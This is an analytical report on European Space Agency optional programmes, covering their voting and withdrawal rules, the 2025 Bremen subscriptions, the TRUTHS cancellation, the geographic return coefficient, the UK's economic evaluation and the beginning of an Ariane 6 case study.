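A proposal for a new programme goes to every member, including those that don't intend to pay for it. The Council accepts it if a majority of all members agree, currently 12 of 23. In June 2025, the Council passed a resolution that allowed work to begin on a new optional programme, European Resilience from Space, in time for ministers to fund it that November (ESA, 2025).

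A member counts as a participating state unless it formally declares that it is not interested within three months of the Council accepting the programme. This default probably matters less than it seems, because governments commit specific sums at ministerial meetings, and a country that offers nothing has a blank entry in the subscription tables.

The participating states then write the Programme Declaration, which sets out the programme's phases and timetable, its financial envelope (the total planned budget), each state's share, and the size and duration of the first binding commitment. A government can therefore support a long project without promising to pay for all of it. For example, ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at CM22* (2022) notes that funding commitments for the second phase of a secure communications programme would become binding only when the participants decided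 to start it.

A state that cannot accept the Declaration by the deadline drops out. Others can join later on terms agreed with the existing participants. In Bremen, Cyprus announced about €8 million for six budget lines before it was an associate member. The pledges were to take effect after it ratified its agreement with ESA.

Participants share the cost by national income with a 25% cap, as for the mandatory activities, unless they all agree otherwise. Article XIII also requires each participant to pay at least a quarter of its percentage on the mandatory scale, so Germany, which pays about a fifth of the mandatory budget, would owe at least 5% of any programme it joined. The participants can waive this minimum too, and they often do. Germany pays only 3% of the cost of Digital Twin Earth, a project to simulate the planet on computers, while Luxembourg pays four times as much.

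### Who votes

A member cannot vote on matters that concern only a programme it has not joined. A participant that falls more than a year behind on its payments to a programme normally loses its vote on that programme.

| Decision | Majority needed |
|---|---|
| Accept a new programme | More than half of all ESA members |
| Adopt a programme's annual budget | Two thirds of participating states |
| Start a new phase | Two thirds of participating states, paying at least two thirds of the contributions |
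| End the programme early | Two thirds of participating states, paying at least two thirds of the contributions |

The double majority for a new phase protects both large and small contributors. A state that pays more than a third of the money can block the phase alone, but the biggest payers cannot start it without enough of the smaller ones. If the vote fails, the states that still want to continue can arrange to do so among themselves, and the others can leave. Annex III gives no similar right to leave to a state that votes against a new phase and loses.

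### Leaving when costs rise

A participant can also leave if the programme becomes much more expensive. Many programmes begin with a phase that defines the project, after which the participants estimate the cost again. If the new estimate is more than 20% above the original envelope, any participant may withdraw. After that, they may withdraw only if the cumulative overrun passes 20% of the envelope, or of the revised envelope if the first phase produced one. Increases due to inflation don't count.

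In theory, a cost estimate could rise by 20% at the end of the definition phase and by another 20% later, a total of 44%, without any participant gaining the right to leave.

A state that withdraws must still pay its share of the contracts ESA already had authority to sign for the current phase, under the current year's budget and earlier ones. Suppose five states start a €500 million programme, and state D's share is 10%. Technical problems raise the estimated cost to €580 million, but no state is allowed to withdraw over a 16% overrun. The estimate then reaches €620 million, 24% over the original, and D withdraws. If ESA has authority for €300 million of contracts by then, D owes €30 million, minus what it has already paid.

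| State | Share | Original commitment | Cost if everyone stays | Cost if D leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | €200 million | €248 million | €262.2 million |
| B | 30% | €150 million | €186 million | €196.7 million |
| C | 15% | €75 million | €93 million | €98.3 million |
| D | 10% | €50 million | €62 million | €30 million |
| E | 5% | €25 million | €31 million | €32.8 million |

D saves €32 million by leaving, and in this example the other states cover that sum in proportion to their shares. They could also cut the project back. One departure makes the programme more expensive for everyone else, which may lead another state to leave.

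The participants can guard against this by agreeing unanimously, in the Declaration, that any participant that leaves must still pay its full share of the original envelope. D would then owe €50 million and save only €12 million. Such a clause makes the programme safer to rely on, but it could deter a cautious government from joining.

A country that leaves ESA also leaves all its optional programmes. Its departure takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice, and it too must pay its share of existing commitments.

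### Rights to the results

ESA owns the satellites and other equipment that an optional programme produces, on behalf of the states that paid for them. Under Article IX, only states that helped fund a programme can ask to be supplied with the products developed in it for their own purposes. If a programme develops a new type of satellite, for example, a participant could order one for national use. The participant pays the full cost of its order, but it can ask ESA whether the contractor's price is fair.

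A company that makes an invention under an ESA contract may keep ownership of it. Article III requires ESA to secure "appropriate" rights of access, disclosure and use for itself, for the participating states and for people and companies in those states. ESA must also tell the participating states about the inventions. The free use that every ESA member enjoys covers only inventions that ESA owns. How much a country gains by joining therefore depends partly on the rights ESA negotiates with its contractors.

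A state that withdraws keeps the rights it has already acquired but gets no rights to what the others develop afterwards. Members of a joint AI project would also have to decide what rights to the model a country keeps after it leaves.

### The Bremen subscriptions

The €22.3 billion that members committed in November 2025 was about 99% of what the Director General had proposed, according to Portugal Space's *Learn about Portugal's subscription to the ESA Ministerial* (2025). Results varied widely between programmes. The table gives some of the more extreme ones from ESA's final record of pledges, in 2025 prices except for Moonlight, which is in 2022 prices.

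| Programme or part of one | Planned (€ million) | Subscribed (€ million) | Subscribed / planned | Largest contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and robotic exploration | 3,773 | 2,976 | 79% | Germany (30%) |
| FutureEO, for Earth science missions | 1,904 | 1,800 | 95% | Germany (31%) |
| Secure communications, Element 3 | 550 | 355 | 65% | Spain (39%) |
| Moonlight, for services around the Moon | 393 | 305 | 78% | Italy (55%) |
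| Future Preparations, for early telecommunications studies | 40 | 20 | 51% | United Kingdom (20%) |
| Resilience programme, Element 1, Phase 1 | 100 | 167 | 167% | Poland (33%) |
| InCubed-3, for commercial Earth observation | 60 | 93 | 154% | France (19%) |
| Resilience programme, ESCA+ | 325 | 325 | 100% | Spain (100%) |

When subscriptions exceeded a programme's envelope by up to 20%, ESA raised the envelope automatically, so some programmes that appear exactly full had drawn more than planned. InCubed-3 and the first phase of the resilience programme exceeded the 20% limit, and their participants had to decide separately what to do with the extra money.

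Norway made all of its contributions subject to confirmation by the end of December, and Belgium made some of its own subject to confirmation by the end of January.

### What the thresholds mean

ESA's subscription tables include a "threshold" column, which is usually blank or marked "N/A". The tables don't define the term, but it is most likely the minimum subscription needed for a programme or mission to go ahead. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at Space19+* (2019) gives thresholds in euros for four missions or groups of missions, and subscriptions exceeded the threshold for all four. Mars exploration had a threshold of €592 million and received just under €596 million. Lagrange, a mission to monitor solar storms, had a threshold of €85 million and an envelope of €230 million, so the threshold was not the full price.

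Later tables mostly give thresholds as percentages. In 2022 the states taking part in Moonlight agreed to lower its threshold to 67%, which suggests that the figure had a practical effect. In 2025 the threshold was 80% for the Copernicus satellites and 60% for new navigation demonstrators, and both were almost fully funded. Exploration had no threshold, so its funding shortfall did not stop it from going ahead.

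ESA often starts programmes before they are fully funded. After the 2012 ministerial meeting in Naples, SpaceNews reported that many of the programmes approved there were still far short of the commitments they needed, and that this was not unusual. Starting early avoids years of waiting for the last few contributors, but it leaves the participants to choose later between paying more and doing less.

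### Exploration

Exploration was €797 million short of its target in Bremen. The shortfalls at the two previous ministerial meetings were €27 million in 2019 and €273 million in 2022, when ESA found €100 million of work to postpone or drop.

Part of the reason is that ESA asked for 27% more than in 2022. Subscriptions rose by 10%, but by ESA's adjustment for inflation they fell by about 2%. France and Britain together offered €270 million less than in 2022. Germany and Italy offered €275 million more, and smaller contributors accounted for most of the remaining increase. Hungary's subscription rose from €11.5 million to €90 million and Canada's from €3 million to €75 million.

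Governments can also say which part of exploration they want to support. Most of Spain's money went to activities in low Earth orbit, and most of Hungary's went to the Moon. Italy divided nearly all of its €835 million fairly evenly between low Earth orbit, the Moon and Mars. Germany, the largest contributor, earmarked €60 million for Mars and left the other €825 million unallocated. ESA therefore has far more freedom to cover gaps with German money than with Spanish money.

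The programme is continuing on a smaller budget. After the meeting, ESA said it had funding to prepare the Rosalind Franklin rover for launch to Mars in 2028 and would also work on a lunar lander called Argonaut. It planned an interim ministerial meeting before the next regular one in 2028, to respond to expected changes in international cooperation.

Ministers are due to hold that meeting in Rome on 15 December 2026, as MeteoWeb's *Roma capitale dello Spazio europeo* (2026) confirmed this month. MeteoWeb's *ESA, a Roma il vertice sul futuro dell'Europa nello Spazio* (2026) lists the main subjects as Europe's presence in low Earth orbit after the International Space Station, its role on the Moon, and future missions to Mars. In September the member states jointly called for stronger European exploration and asked ESA to prepare options.

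According to The Brussels Times' *ESA outlines 'realistic' space ambitions ahead of key funding and policy decisions*, ESA expects ministers meeting in Rome to prepare for decisions on programmes and funding in 2028, and to allow early work within existing budgets. They are not expected to close the funding gap at that meeting.

### Moonlight and the power to block

Moonlight is a plan for communication and navigation services around the Moon. Nine states were paying for it after Bremen.

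| Country | Subscription (€ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 168.01 | 55.1% |
| United Kingdom | 110.03 | 36.1% |
| Spain | 15.92 | 5.2% |
| Switzerland | 7.04 | 2.3% |
| Five others | 4.06 | 1.3% |

Under the default rules in Annex III, a new phase would need the support of six of the nine states, and those states must have subscribed at least two thirds of the money. Britain and Italy can each block a new phase alone; without Britain, for example, the other states have only 64%. But the two of them would still need four other states to approve one, so Luxembourg, Greece, Norway and Hungary could block it if all four refused. Those four have subscribed €2.5 million between them, less than 1% of the total.

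Each state's vote on an annual budget counts equally, however much it contributes. Moonlight's seven smaller contributors could in theory pass a budget over the objections of Italy and Britain, as long as it stayed within the agreed envelope. They would be foolish to try, because those two governments provide 91% of the money and the programme is still €88 million short of its envelope.

In Bremen the participants decided not to go ahead with ASSIGN, a proposed new part of the programme. They could drop it without asking the other ESA members, and the rest of Moonlight continued. Canada has since joined Moonlight. MeteoWeb's *Il Consiglio dell'ESA approva iniziative strategiche per potenziare le capacità spaziali europee* (2026) reports that the Council approved this in March, along with Canada's entry into the resilience programme and two others. Under Article XIV, a non-member such as Canada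 may receive a vote on a programme it joins, which would slightly change the arithmetic above.

### The resilience programme

European Resilience from Space is meant to give governments frequent, detailed satellite images for civil and security purposes. They would pool images from their own satellites and add new satellites to fill the gaps. *FutureEO post CM25*, a set of ESA slides by Floberghagen, describes the programme as "massively subscribed".

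That is true of the first phase of its main element, which drew €167 million in subscriptions for a €100 million envelope. The Bremen tables show no subscriptions to the second phase, which has a €250 million envelope. ESA kept subscriptions open into 2026 so that governments could fit the new programme into their budgets, and Estonia had already indicated another €10 million for the first phase. Support for the preparatory work is only weak evidence that governments will pay for the full system.

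Poland's €55 million is 33.0% of the first phase. If only first-phase subscriptions counted in a vote on the next phase, Poland would have needed another €0.9 million to be able to block it alone.

Spain went furthest, putting €325 million into ESCA+, almost twice what 19 countries together put into the first phase. As the only contributor, Spain gets the use of ESA's engineers and contracting staff, controls any vote that concerns ESCA+ alone, and can expect its own industry to do most of the work. This is closer to hiring ESA than to sharing a project with other governments. Other countries may still benefit if Spain later shares the images, but Spain would be in a strong position to negotiate access because it is paying for the satellites.

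### TRUTHS

TRUTHS was a planned climate satellite. It would have measured the sunlight reaching the Earth and the light reflected back into space, accurately enough to be used as a reference for correcting other satellites' measurements. One country paid for nearly all of TRUTHS, although many would have benefited from better climate data.

In 2019 Britain provided €27.7 million of the €32 million for the first phase. By the end of the 2022 ministerial meeting it had committed €177.6 million of the €200.9 million total, or 88%. Switzerland, Greece, the Czech Republic, Spain and Romania provided the rest. The total passed the 80% threshold on an envelope of €227 million. The other five countries' commitments alone would have covered only 10% of the envelope.

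British companies did much of the work. The UK government's *COP28* announcement reported contracts of nearly £95 million for Airbus UK to design and develop the satellite and £9 million for Teledyne e2v to work on a sensor.

Britain then stopped funding TRUTHS. Fletcher (2025), in *Agency Report*, a presentation for the UK Space Agency, gave the reason as "affordability constraints" and said the decision was not a judgement on the mission's value. The government wanted to put growth and national security first. Its space budget rose 8% in 2025/26, so this was a choice between space projects as well as a response to tight public finances. Wall, in *ESA Drops Truths Mission from Funding Plan*, reported that ESA had removed TRUTHS from the package it would put to ministers in Bremen.

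Britain apparently could not have used the 20% rule to leave. ESA says in an update to *A benchmark for climate data* (2021) that the mission was progressing as planned and had demonstrated its performance and technological readiness. Britain instead transferred €77.8 million to other Earth-observation programmes, and their participating states approved the transfers where required. The other €100 million or so had probably gone into work already done or under contract. The Czech Republic and Greece also moved some of their money elsewhere.

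Most of the transferred money went to FutureEO, where it made up €83.5 million (in 2025 prices) of the €90 million that Britain subscribed in Bremen, so only €6.5 million was new. ESA as a whole therefore lost less than TRUTHS did, and the states that accepted the transfers gained a larger British contribution to their own programmes.

The other participants could perhaps have insisted that Britain honour its full subscription. But they would still have needed someone to pay for the satellite's remaining development, its launch and its operation, and nobody did. ESA suspended the mission. Its entry in the World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* database, last updated in February 2026, lists it as cancelled. NASA is developing an instrument with a similar purpose, CLARREO Pathfinder, for the International Space Station.

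### Do shared needs go unfunded?

TRUTHS looks like a public good, useful to every country whether it paid or not, so the others had a reason to let Britain pay. The smaller subscriptions and the absence of France, Germany and Italy fit this explanation. Those three may also have had other priorities, since they were all paying for other climate and weather satellites.

Something similar may be happening with Future Preparations, which pays for early studies in satellite communications. It received about half of the €40 million planned in Bremen, while a related budget line for making companies more competitive was fully funded at €455 million. In 2019 the early studies got two thirds of their target, and the equivalent competitiveness line got two and a half times its target. France put €174 million into competitiveness that year and €2 million into the studies. Governments seem much keener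 to support products that their own companies will sell than general studies that anyone might use.

But countries do sometimes fund shared needs through optional programmes. In 2022, 17 countries subscribed €87 million to CLIMATE-SPACE, a climate-data programme with a target of €81 million. Germany, the largest contributor, paid only 23%. Aeolus-2, a satellite for measuring winds, also drew more than its target. In Bremen, Britain itself gave €132 million to Vigil, which will warn of dangerous solar storms and is as much a public good as TRUTHS. Commercial programmes can also be underfunded. An earlier version of InCubed, which helps companies develop products, received only 40% of its target in 2019.

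TRUTHS was unusually fragile because it depended so heavily on one government. By contrast, if Germany had left CLIMATE-SPACE, the other states could have carried on with three quarters of the money. The threshold rule does not protect against this dependence because it is based on a programme's total funding, regardless of how many countries provide it. A rule that no state could supply more than half the funding of a programme that others rely on would have exposed the problem in 2022, and would also have stopped TRUTHS from starting on those terms. If the same limit had applied to every programme, it would have ruled out Spain's satellites and Italy's 55% share of Moonlight.

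Making such projects mandatory would protect them from a single government's change of mind, but every member would have to agree on the money, as with the science budget. Optional programmes let Poland and Spain start work on security satellites within months of the Council's resolution. They also allowed an on-schedule mission to end because its main sponsor preferred to spend the money on something else.

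## The return coefficient and Britain's account with ESA

*Annex V* of the ESA Convention defines the return coefficient exactly, and the full text is on the website of JAXA, the Japanese space agency.

Return coefficient = share of the weighted value of all contracts placed in member states ÷ share of contributions

Suppose a state pays 10% of all contributions and its companies win €425 million of €5 billion in weighted contracts, or 8.5%. Its coefficient is 8.5 ÷ 10 = 0.85. To reach 0.90, its companies need 9% of the total, or €450 million, so they are €25 million short. ESA could give them €25 million of work that would otherwise go to other countries. If it placed extra contracts instead, it would need about €27.5 million, because the total would grow too.

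If one member's coefficient is above 1, at least one other's must be below 1. A minimum coefficient therefore also limits how high any member's coefficient can go. If a state pays 20% of contributions and all the others have a coefficient of 0.8, its own is 1.8. If the others all have 0.96, its own is 1.16.

### Why a coefficient of 1 does not return every euro

The coefficient compares a state's share of contracts with its share of contributions. Even a state with a perfect coefficient of 1 gets back less in contracts than it pays in, because ESA spends some of the money on its own staff and running costs. If members pay in €6 billion and €5 billion goes into contracts, a state that pays 10% contributes €600 million, and with a coefficient of 1 its companies get €500 million.

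In the technical annex to *Evaluating the benefits of the UK's investments in the European Space Agency*, an evaluation for the UK Space Agency, Bryan, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) put the average difference between Britain's contributions and its contracts at 16.9% from 2013 to 2022. They used this as a mark-up on the value of the contracts, which implies that about 86 cents of each euro came back as work. Some of the difference probably reflects Britain's low return in those years rather than ESA's overheads.

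### What counts as a country's work

The Council sets the weights for technological interest and can apply more than one to a large contract. Under the weights ESRO adopted in 1965, for example, a €10 million contract with €6 million of spacecraft design and €4 million of building work would count as €7 million. A country that gets mostly routine work can therefore have a low coefficient even if it receives a lot of money. ESA must separately assess how much advanced research and development each country receives, because a country with a good overall coefficient may still have a poor share of the most valuable work.

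Deciding which country a company belongs to can be difficult, since the largest space companies operate in several. Annex V therefore sets criteria beyond the registered office, and the Council decides doubtful cases. ESA says its auditors look closely at subsidiaries and at companies in countries with a low return, and care most about where a company adds value, so opening a small office in such a country should not be enough to make a bid count as local.

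Participating states can also agree unanimously to leave an optional programme out of the overall coefficient.

### What ESA must do about a shortfall

ESA calculates the coefficients every quarter and formally reviews them every three years. If a country is below the lower limit at a review, the Director General must propose measures to correct the shortfall within a year, following the normal rules for placing contracts. If the country is still below the limit a year later, the Director General must propose new measures that put correcting the shortfall ahead of those rules.

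Annex V does not list the measures. ESA could presumably accept a more expensive bid or place a contract without competition, though the proposals go to the Council first. ESA cannot decide alone to shut out companies from countries with a surplus. If it wants to exclude a company from competing in a particular field for reasons of industrial policy, that company's government must agree.

### How the lower limit has changed

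Annex V set the lower limit for the return coefficient at 0.8 for the first three years. The Council can change the limit after each review but can never set it below 0.8.

By the end of 1996 the minimum return coefficient was 0.96, and Sweden, Switzerland and Finland were below it. In ESA's *Resolution on the European Space Agency's industrial policy* (1997), ministers ordered special measures worth 33 million ECU (the unit that preceded the euro) to bring Sweden and Switzerland up to 0.96. Members with a surplus of work worth more than 10 million ECU had to pay for these measures, each in proportion to its surplus.

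The ministers also decided to close the existing account, which dated from 1972, at the end of 1999 and open a new one the next day. They wanted more open competition, and old imbalances would have kept influencing who won new contracts. They adopted different guarantees for different kinds of programme, which is one reason sources give different limits.

| Figure | What it applies to | Origin |
|---|---|---|
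| 0.8 | Overall coefficient, as the lowest limit the Council may ever set | Annex V, 1975 |
| 0.96 | Overall coefficient at the end of 1996 | Limit then in force |
| 0.9 | Mandatory activities, at each three-year review | 1997 resolution |
| 80% | A state's work in a new optional development programme, compared with the share its initial contribution would justify | 1997 resolution |
| 0.98 | Overall coefficient, as an example | ESA's guide to its industrial policy |

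The overall limit that applies today is unclear. ESA's guide describes the main rule since 1997 as a ratio of "X per cent" by the end of a given period and gives 0.98 only as an example. The limit is at least 0.8 and may well be 0.98. ESA also says it has fixed minimum returns for each category of programme, and that a surplus in one programme cannot make up for a deficit in another.

The main report of the British evaluation (Bryan, Coringrato and colleagues, 2025) says that return figures are cumulative over the current accounting period, which runs from the last quarter of 2015 to the last quarter of 2029. There are reviews along the way, but a country that won little work in 2017 still has that shortfall in its account today.

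### How a bidder builds a team

Suppose four states are paying for a €200 million satellite contract, and a company in state A wants to lead the work.

| State | Share of cost | Work its companies should get |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | €90 million |
| B | 25% | €50 million |
| C | 20% | €40 million |
| D | 10% | €20 million |

The bidder looks for partners in the other three states. The only suitable company in D makes antennas, and the satellite needs only €12 million of them. The bidder could look for another €8 million of work for D, perhaps by giving a software company there a task the bidder would normally do itself. But each extra company adds a contract to manage and another place where parts might not fit together.

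The 1997 resolution partly eased this problem by letting governments' contributions change once the team was known. A state's companies had to get at least 80% of the work that its initial contribution justified, and the state would then pay for what they won, up to 120% of that contribution. In this example, D's companies would need only €16 million of work, and D would pay that amount. If companies in A did the remaining €4 million, A would pay €94 million. ESA's newer "fair contribution" approach takes this idea further.

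ESA sometimes restricts the role of the biggest contractors to leave room for smaller ones. It also supervises how the prime contractor chooses its subcontractors. *European Policies and the Space Industry Value Chain* (Zervos, 2018) describes the procedure ESA introduced for major projects in 2012. The bidder submits a plan showing what it will make itself, what it will buy, and how this meets the geographic requirements. ESA negotiates the plan before signing the contract. When the prime contractor evaluates offers from subcontractors, an ESA representative can sit on the panel. The contractor then recommends a winner, and ESA normally has five working days to accept the recommendation or refer it to a joint board. A company that loses because of its nationality cannot take that complaint to ESA's ombudsman.

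Zervos worries that this makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. If a subcontractor delivers a faulty part, the prime contractor can say that ESA helped to choose it. A prime contractor may also reject a good subcontractor for its own reasons, such as competing with it in another market.

A protected supplier may also raise its price. Zervos illustrates this with a model of one American and one European satellite builder. When both can buy parts on an open market, each government pays 31.6 per satellite, in the model's units. When each builder must use a single supplier from its own side of the Atlantic, the price is 44, or 39% more. These numbers come from assumptions, not real contracts, and the model treats Europe as one market. But a similar problem could arise within ESA if D has only one antenna maker, because that company would know the bidder needs it.

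### How Britain closed its deficit

Britain had a low return for years. By the end of 2024 its coefficient was 0.99, meaning that it had received 99% of its fair share of the contracts ESA placed, and it was €41.18 million short of its ideal share. The executive summary of the evaluation by RAND Europe and Ipsos UK (2025) describes the coefficient as 99 cents of contracts for every euro Britain invested, but that leaves out the money that never becomes contracts.

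One large contract can turn a deficit of €41 million into a surplus. Airbus UK's contract to build Solar Orbiter, a spacecraft that studies the Sun, was worth €131 million.

The UK Space Agency and ESA set up a joint task force to reduce the deficit. According to Bryan, Coringrato and colleagues, its measures included:

- €3.4 million to extend support for start-ups at ESA's British business incubators for four years
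- €2 million for Britain's first Φ-lab, an ESA centre that links researchers, companies and investors
- a broker to put companies with useful technology in touch with product developers
- a data system that tracks Britain's returns across all of ESA's programmes
- early notice of ESA's invitations to bid, and free workshops on writing bids

The UK government's *UK space sector factsheet* (2025) attributes €134 million of additional contracts to the improvement in Britain's return. Chris Bryant, then a minister, told a UK Parliament committee that the latest quarter had been Britain's best ever in ESA, though he added that he might be wrong.

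Bryan, Coringrato and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the task force, but they do not estimate how many of the contracts British companies would have won without it. ESA was itself obliged to correct low returns. The timing of large awards may also have mattered. In 2024 Airbus UK began a €47 million contract to develop Vigil, the solar-storm mission, after Britain had agreed to pay about 60% of the mission's budget.

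Work can still be unevenly spread within a country whose national return is balanced. One large corporation received about 47% of the value of all British contracts. The East of England, the South East and London together received 82%, and Scotland 3.2%, although these regional figures go by where a company has its headquarters, which may not be where its engineers work.

### What the contracts did for British companies

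The UK Space Agency commissioned the evaluation from the research institute RAND Europe and the research company Ipsos UK in November 2023. They interviewed 102 people, reviewed documents and scientific publications, and linked ESA's contract records to official statistics on companies up to 2022. The contract data start in 2012 or 2013 for most programmes, but some exploration data go back to 2000.

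The table shows the estimated effect of £1 million in ESA contracts on a company, averaged over the years after the award.

| Outcome | Average increase | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover | 8.2% | 6.1–10.3% |
| Gross value added (GVA) | 6.7% | 2.2–11.2% |
| Employment | 3.3% | 0.8–5.7% |
| Research and development (R&D) employment | 6.1% | 3.8–8.3% |
| GVA per worker | 3.9% | 2.0–5.9% |
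| R&D spending | 6.6% | 3.1–10.2% |

GVA is the value of what a company produces minus the cost of the goods and services it buys in. The effect on R&D spending peaked four years after the award and faded within about ten. The effect on GVA per worker became statistically significant only in the fifth year, so a study that followed companies for three or four years would have missed it.

The researchers compared companies that already had an ESA contract with companies that would get one later. Companies that win these contracts are unusual, so comparing them with ordinary companies would be misleading. Suppose one company wins its first contract in 2014 and another in 2019. If GVA per worker rises by 6% at the first company between 2013 and 2016, and by 2% at the second, the researchers would attribute the difference of four percentage points to the contract.

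The comparison is valid only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the contracts. They did grow at the same rate before the contracts, which is good evidence but not proof. A company might win a contract because it has just hired an excellent team, and that team might have made it grow even without ESA.

It is also hard to tell how much of the gain was new to the British economy. The number of people claiming unemployment benefits near the contractors did not change significantly, and the researchers concluded that the extra staff had come from other companies. They therefore left the employment gains out of the benefits and counted only GVA per worker. Even this may include some displacement, because if a car maker's best engineers move to a satellite company, productivity could rise at one and fall at the other.

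None of this tests geographic return itself. The study estimates how winning an ESA contract affects a company, and the effect could be the same if the company had won the contract in an open competition with no national shares. The study also does not show that ESA contracts help companies more than the same money spent on a national programme.

### £7.49 for every £1

The evaluation's best-known result is that each £1 of public money spent on ESA produced £7.49 of direct benefit to the British economy. Bryan, Coringrato and colleagues divided an estimated £27.802 billion of extra GVA by £3.714 billion of public costs, both in 2023 prices. Nearly all of the cost was Britain's contributions to ESA from 2013 to 2022, and £58 million was UK Space Agency overheads. However, in the technical annex, Bryan, O'Brien and colleagues also describe estimating contributions for 2000 to 2012, so the years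 the calculation covers are not entirely clear.

To turn percentages into pounds, the researchers multiplied the estimated effect on GVA per worker by the average contractor's GVA per worker, its number of employees and the value of the contracts. They counted eight years of benefits, beginning in the fifth year after the award. For example, a company with 200 workers who each add £80,000 of value has a GVA of £16 million. If £1 million of contracts raises that by 3.9%, the gain is £624,000 a year, or about £5 million over eight years before discounting.

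This makes the result very sensitive to company size. By the same calculation, a company with 5,000 workers would gain £15.6 million a year from a £1 million contract, which is hard to believe. The researchers found no significant difference in effect between small and large companies, but a real difference could be hard to detect when so few contractors are large.

Because the largest company could distort the average, the analysts replaced its figures with those of the next largest, a standard statistical technique. They rejected the usual alternative, dropping the largest and smallest 10% of companies, because it would exclude the company with nearly half of the contract value. That method would have reduced the average company size to about a quarter and, if nothing else changed, the return from £7.49 to about £1.90. With no adjustment, the return would be more than £20.

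The researchers' range of £1.33 to £13.65 reflects only the statistical uncertainty about the effect on GVA per worker. If the low end of that range were combined with the smaller average company, the benefits would be about 33p per £1 of cost. ESA contracts probably help British companies, but the evidence does not establish how large the benefits are relative to the cost.

The researchers got £6.42 per £1 after adding the companies' own extra spending on research and equipment and counting only the administrative part of the public cost. They left out wider benefits, such as better weather forecasts and knowledge that spreads to companies without ESA contracts, so the total could be higher than either figure. A 2022 evaluation had estimated £2.82 of direct benefits per £1, mostly from companies' own projections, and another £6.98 from wider benefits, based on a review of other research.

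RAND Europe and Ipsos UK's executive summary also gives a return of £7.49 per £1, but it puts the economic impact at £7.004 billion and the cost at £2.440 billion, which imply a return of only £2.87. The summary bases the impact on the same 3.9% increase in GVA per worker, and the cost on contributions from 2013 to 2022, overheads and "some additional costs".

The two totals are most likely left over from an earlier version of the calculation. The £7.004 billion is almost exactly a quarter of £27.802 billion, which is about what the researchers would have got by dropping the largest and smallest companies. That would explain the lower impact but not the lower cost. There is no correction in the list of updates to RAND Europe and Ipsos UK's publications, which ends in August 2025. The main report and the annex both support £27.802 billion and £3.714 billion, so those are the better figures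 to use.

The UK government has since cited the £7.49 in its case for spending on space. It did so again in a letter to a parliamentary committee in May 2026, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). By then the UK Space Agency, which had commissioned the evaluation, had merged into its parent ministry.

### Does geographic return make governments pay more?

Defenders of geographic return often argue that governments would contribute less without it. This is plausible, since a minister can tell parliament that the money will come back as work for local companies. Zervos makes this argument but does not measure the effect. ESA's Director General has defended the rule (European Spaceflight, *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as "Fundamental"*), even while ESA planned to relax it for a competition to develop new rockets. In *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, the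 industry association Eurospace wants any reform to protect member states' investments, especially those of countries with young space industries.

There appears to be no econometric study of whether geographic return raises contributions. The claim that it does rests mainly on testimony from officials and companies, many of whom have an interest in the answer.

Governments' behaviour gives some support to the idea that a better return makes a country more willing to contribute. Italy threatened to leave ESRO in 1968 largely because its companies had so little work on two satellites, and Britain tried to leave ELDO when most of its remaining payments would have gone to French and German industry. These cases suggest that a very poor return can make a country want to leave, but they are little evidence of whether raising a return from 0.90 to 0.99 makes a government more generous.

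Britain's recent record does not suggest that a good return leads a member to pledge more. Britain pledged 11.4% of ESA's funding in 2019 and 11.2% in 2022, according to RAND Europe and Ipsos UK. In November 2025, when its return was close to 1, it pledged £1.7 billion, according to the UK Space Agency's *Space firms to scale-up and thrive in Britain with government backing*. That was less than 9% of what all the members pledged. This is weak evidence, because Britain's public finances were tight and it might have pledged even less if its return had been worse.

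Governments will sometimes pay for a joint project without this kind of guarantee. CERN's founders chose to give contracts to the best bidder, and European states still funded it. But CERN's members cannot choose each year's programmes one by one, as ESA's members can with optional programmes, so a government unhappy with its share of CERN's work has fewer ways to cut its payments.

A proper study would compare countries' pledges after periods of high and low return. It would also have to account for the effect of contributions on the coefficient. When a government starts paying more, its share of contributions rises at once, but its companies may need several years to win the extra work, so its coefficient falls in the meantime. A simple comparison could then make it look as if a low return encourages governments to pay more. ESA has the quarterly figures needed for such a study, but according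 to Zervos it publishes only data that all its members have agreed to release.

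## Ariane 6 and the division of work among countries

Critics of geographic return often cite Ariane 6, Europe's rocket for heavy satellites. Thirteen states paid to develop it through an optional programme, and their companies build its parts. It first flew four years late, and governments still subsidise its operation, although they had hoped it would not need such subsidies.

### The 2014 decision

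Ariane 6 replaced Ariane 5, whose operator, Arianespace, led the world market for commercial launches for two decades until the American company SpaceX overtook it in 2017. European governments had anticipated this competition, and ministers approved the new rocket in Luxembourg in December 2014. *La politique des lanceurs spatiaux* (2019), a report by France's national auditor, the Cour des comptes, describes the design as a compromise between governments, space agencies and industry. Governments wanted to launch their own satellites without depending on a foreign power, and to compete for commercial customers without subsidies. They also wanted each contributing state to get its fair share of the work, so geographic return influenced the project from the start.

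The aerospace groups Airbus and Safran had proposed the design. They combined their rocket businesses in a new company, ArianeGroup, which became prime contractor and majority owner of Arianespace. In a reply printed with the audit, the heads of ArianeGroup and Arianespace said that Ariane 5 cost €20,000 per kilogram put into orbit and that Ariane 6 would cut this by 40%. They expected to save money through higher production and a design that customers could adapt, with two boosters (Ariane 62) or four (Ariane 64). The design used familiar technology instead of a reusable rocket because, according to the auditors, European space organisations did not believe in reuse in 2014. Familiar technology was also meant to save time, with a first flight planned for the summer of 2020.

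States committed €4 billion to developing Ariane 6 in 2014, and France paid half. France also paid 58% of a further €431 million in 2016 and 69% of €376 million in 2018. In total, it paid about €2.5 billion of €4.8 billion, or 52%. Wikipedia's *Ariane 6* lists France's share as 55.3%, Germany's as 21% and Italy's as 7.6%, with ten other states paying the rest, and gives the project cost as €3.7 billion. The two totals probably cover different things. Either may leave out the €400 million that industry said it was investing itself, or the further overruns of nearly €600 million that, by early 2019, the French space agency, CNES, was expecting.

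France's share rose with each round because France wanted the rocket most. It values independent access to space and also has a military reason to pay. GRIP (2026), a Belgian research group, explains that Ariane has helped France keep the skills and factories it needs for its nuclear missiles. France pays 84% of the cost of the launch base in French Guiana, according to the Cour des comptes.

### Who builds what

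| Part | Where companies build it |
|---|---|
| Main stage | Les Mureaux, France |
| Vulcain engine, for the main stage | Vernon, France |
| Upper stage | Germany |
| Vinci engine, for the upper stage | Vernon; moving to Lampoldshausen, Germany |
| Oxygen pumps for both engines | Italy; moving to Vernon |
| Boosters | A joint venture of ArianeGroup and the Italian company Avio |
| Batteries | France |

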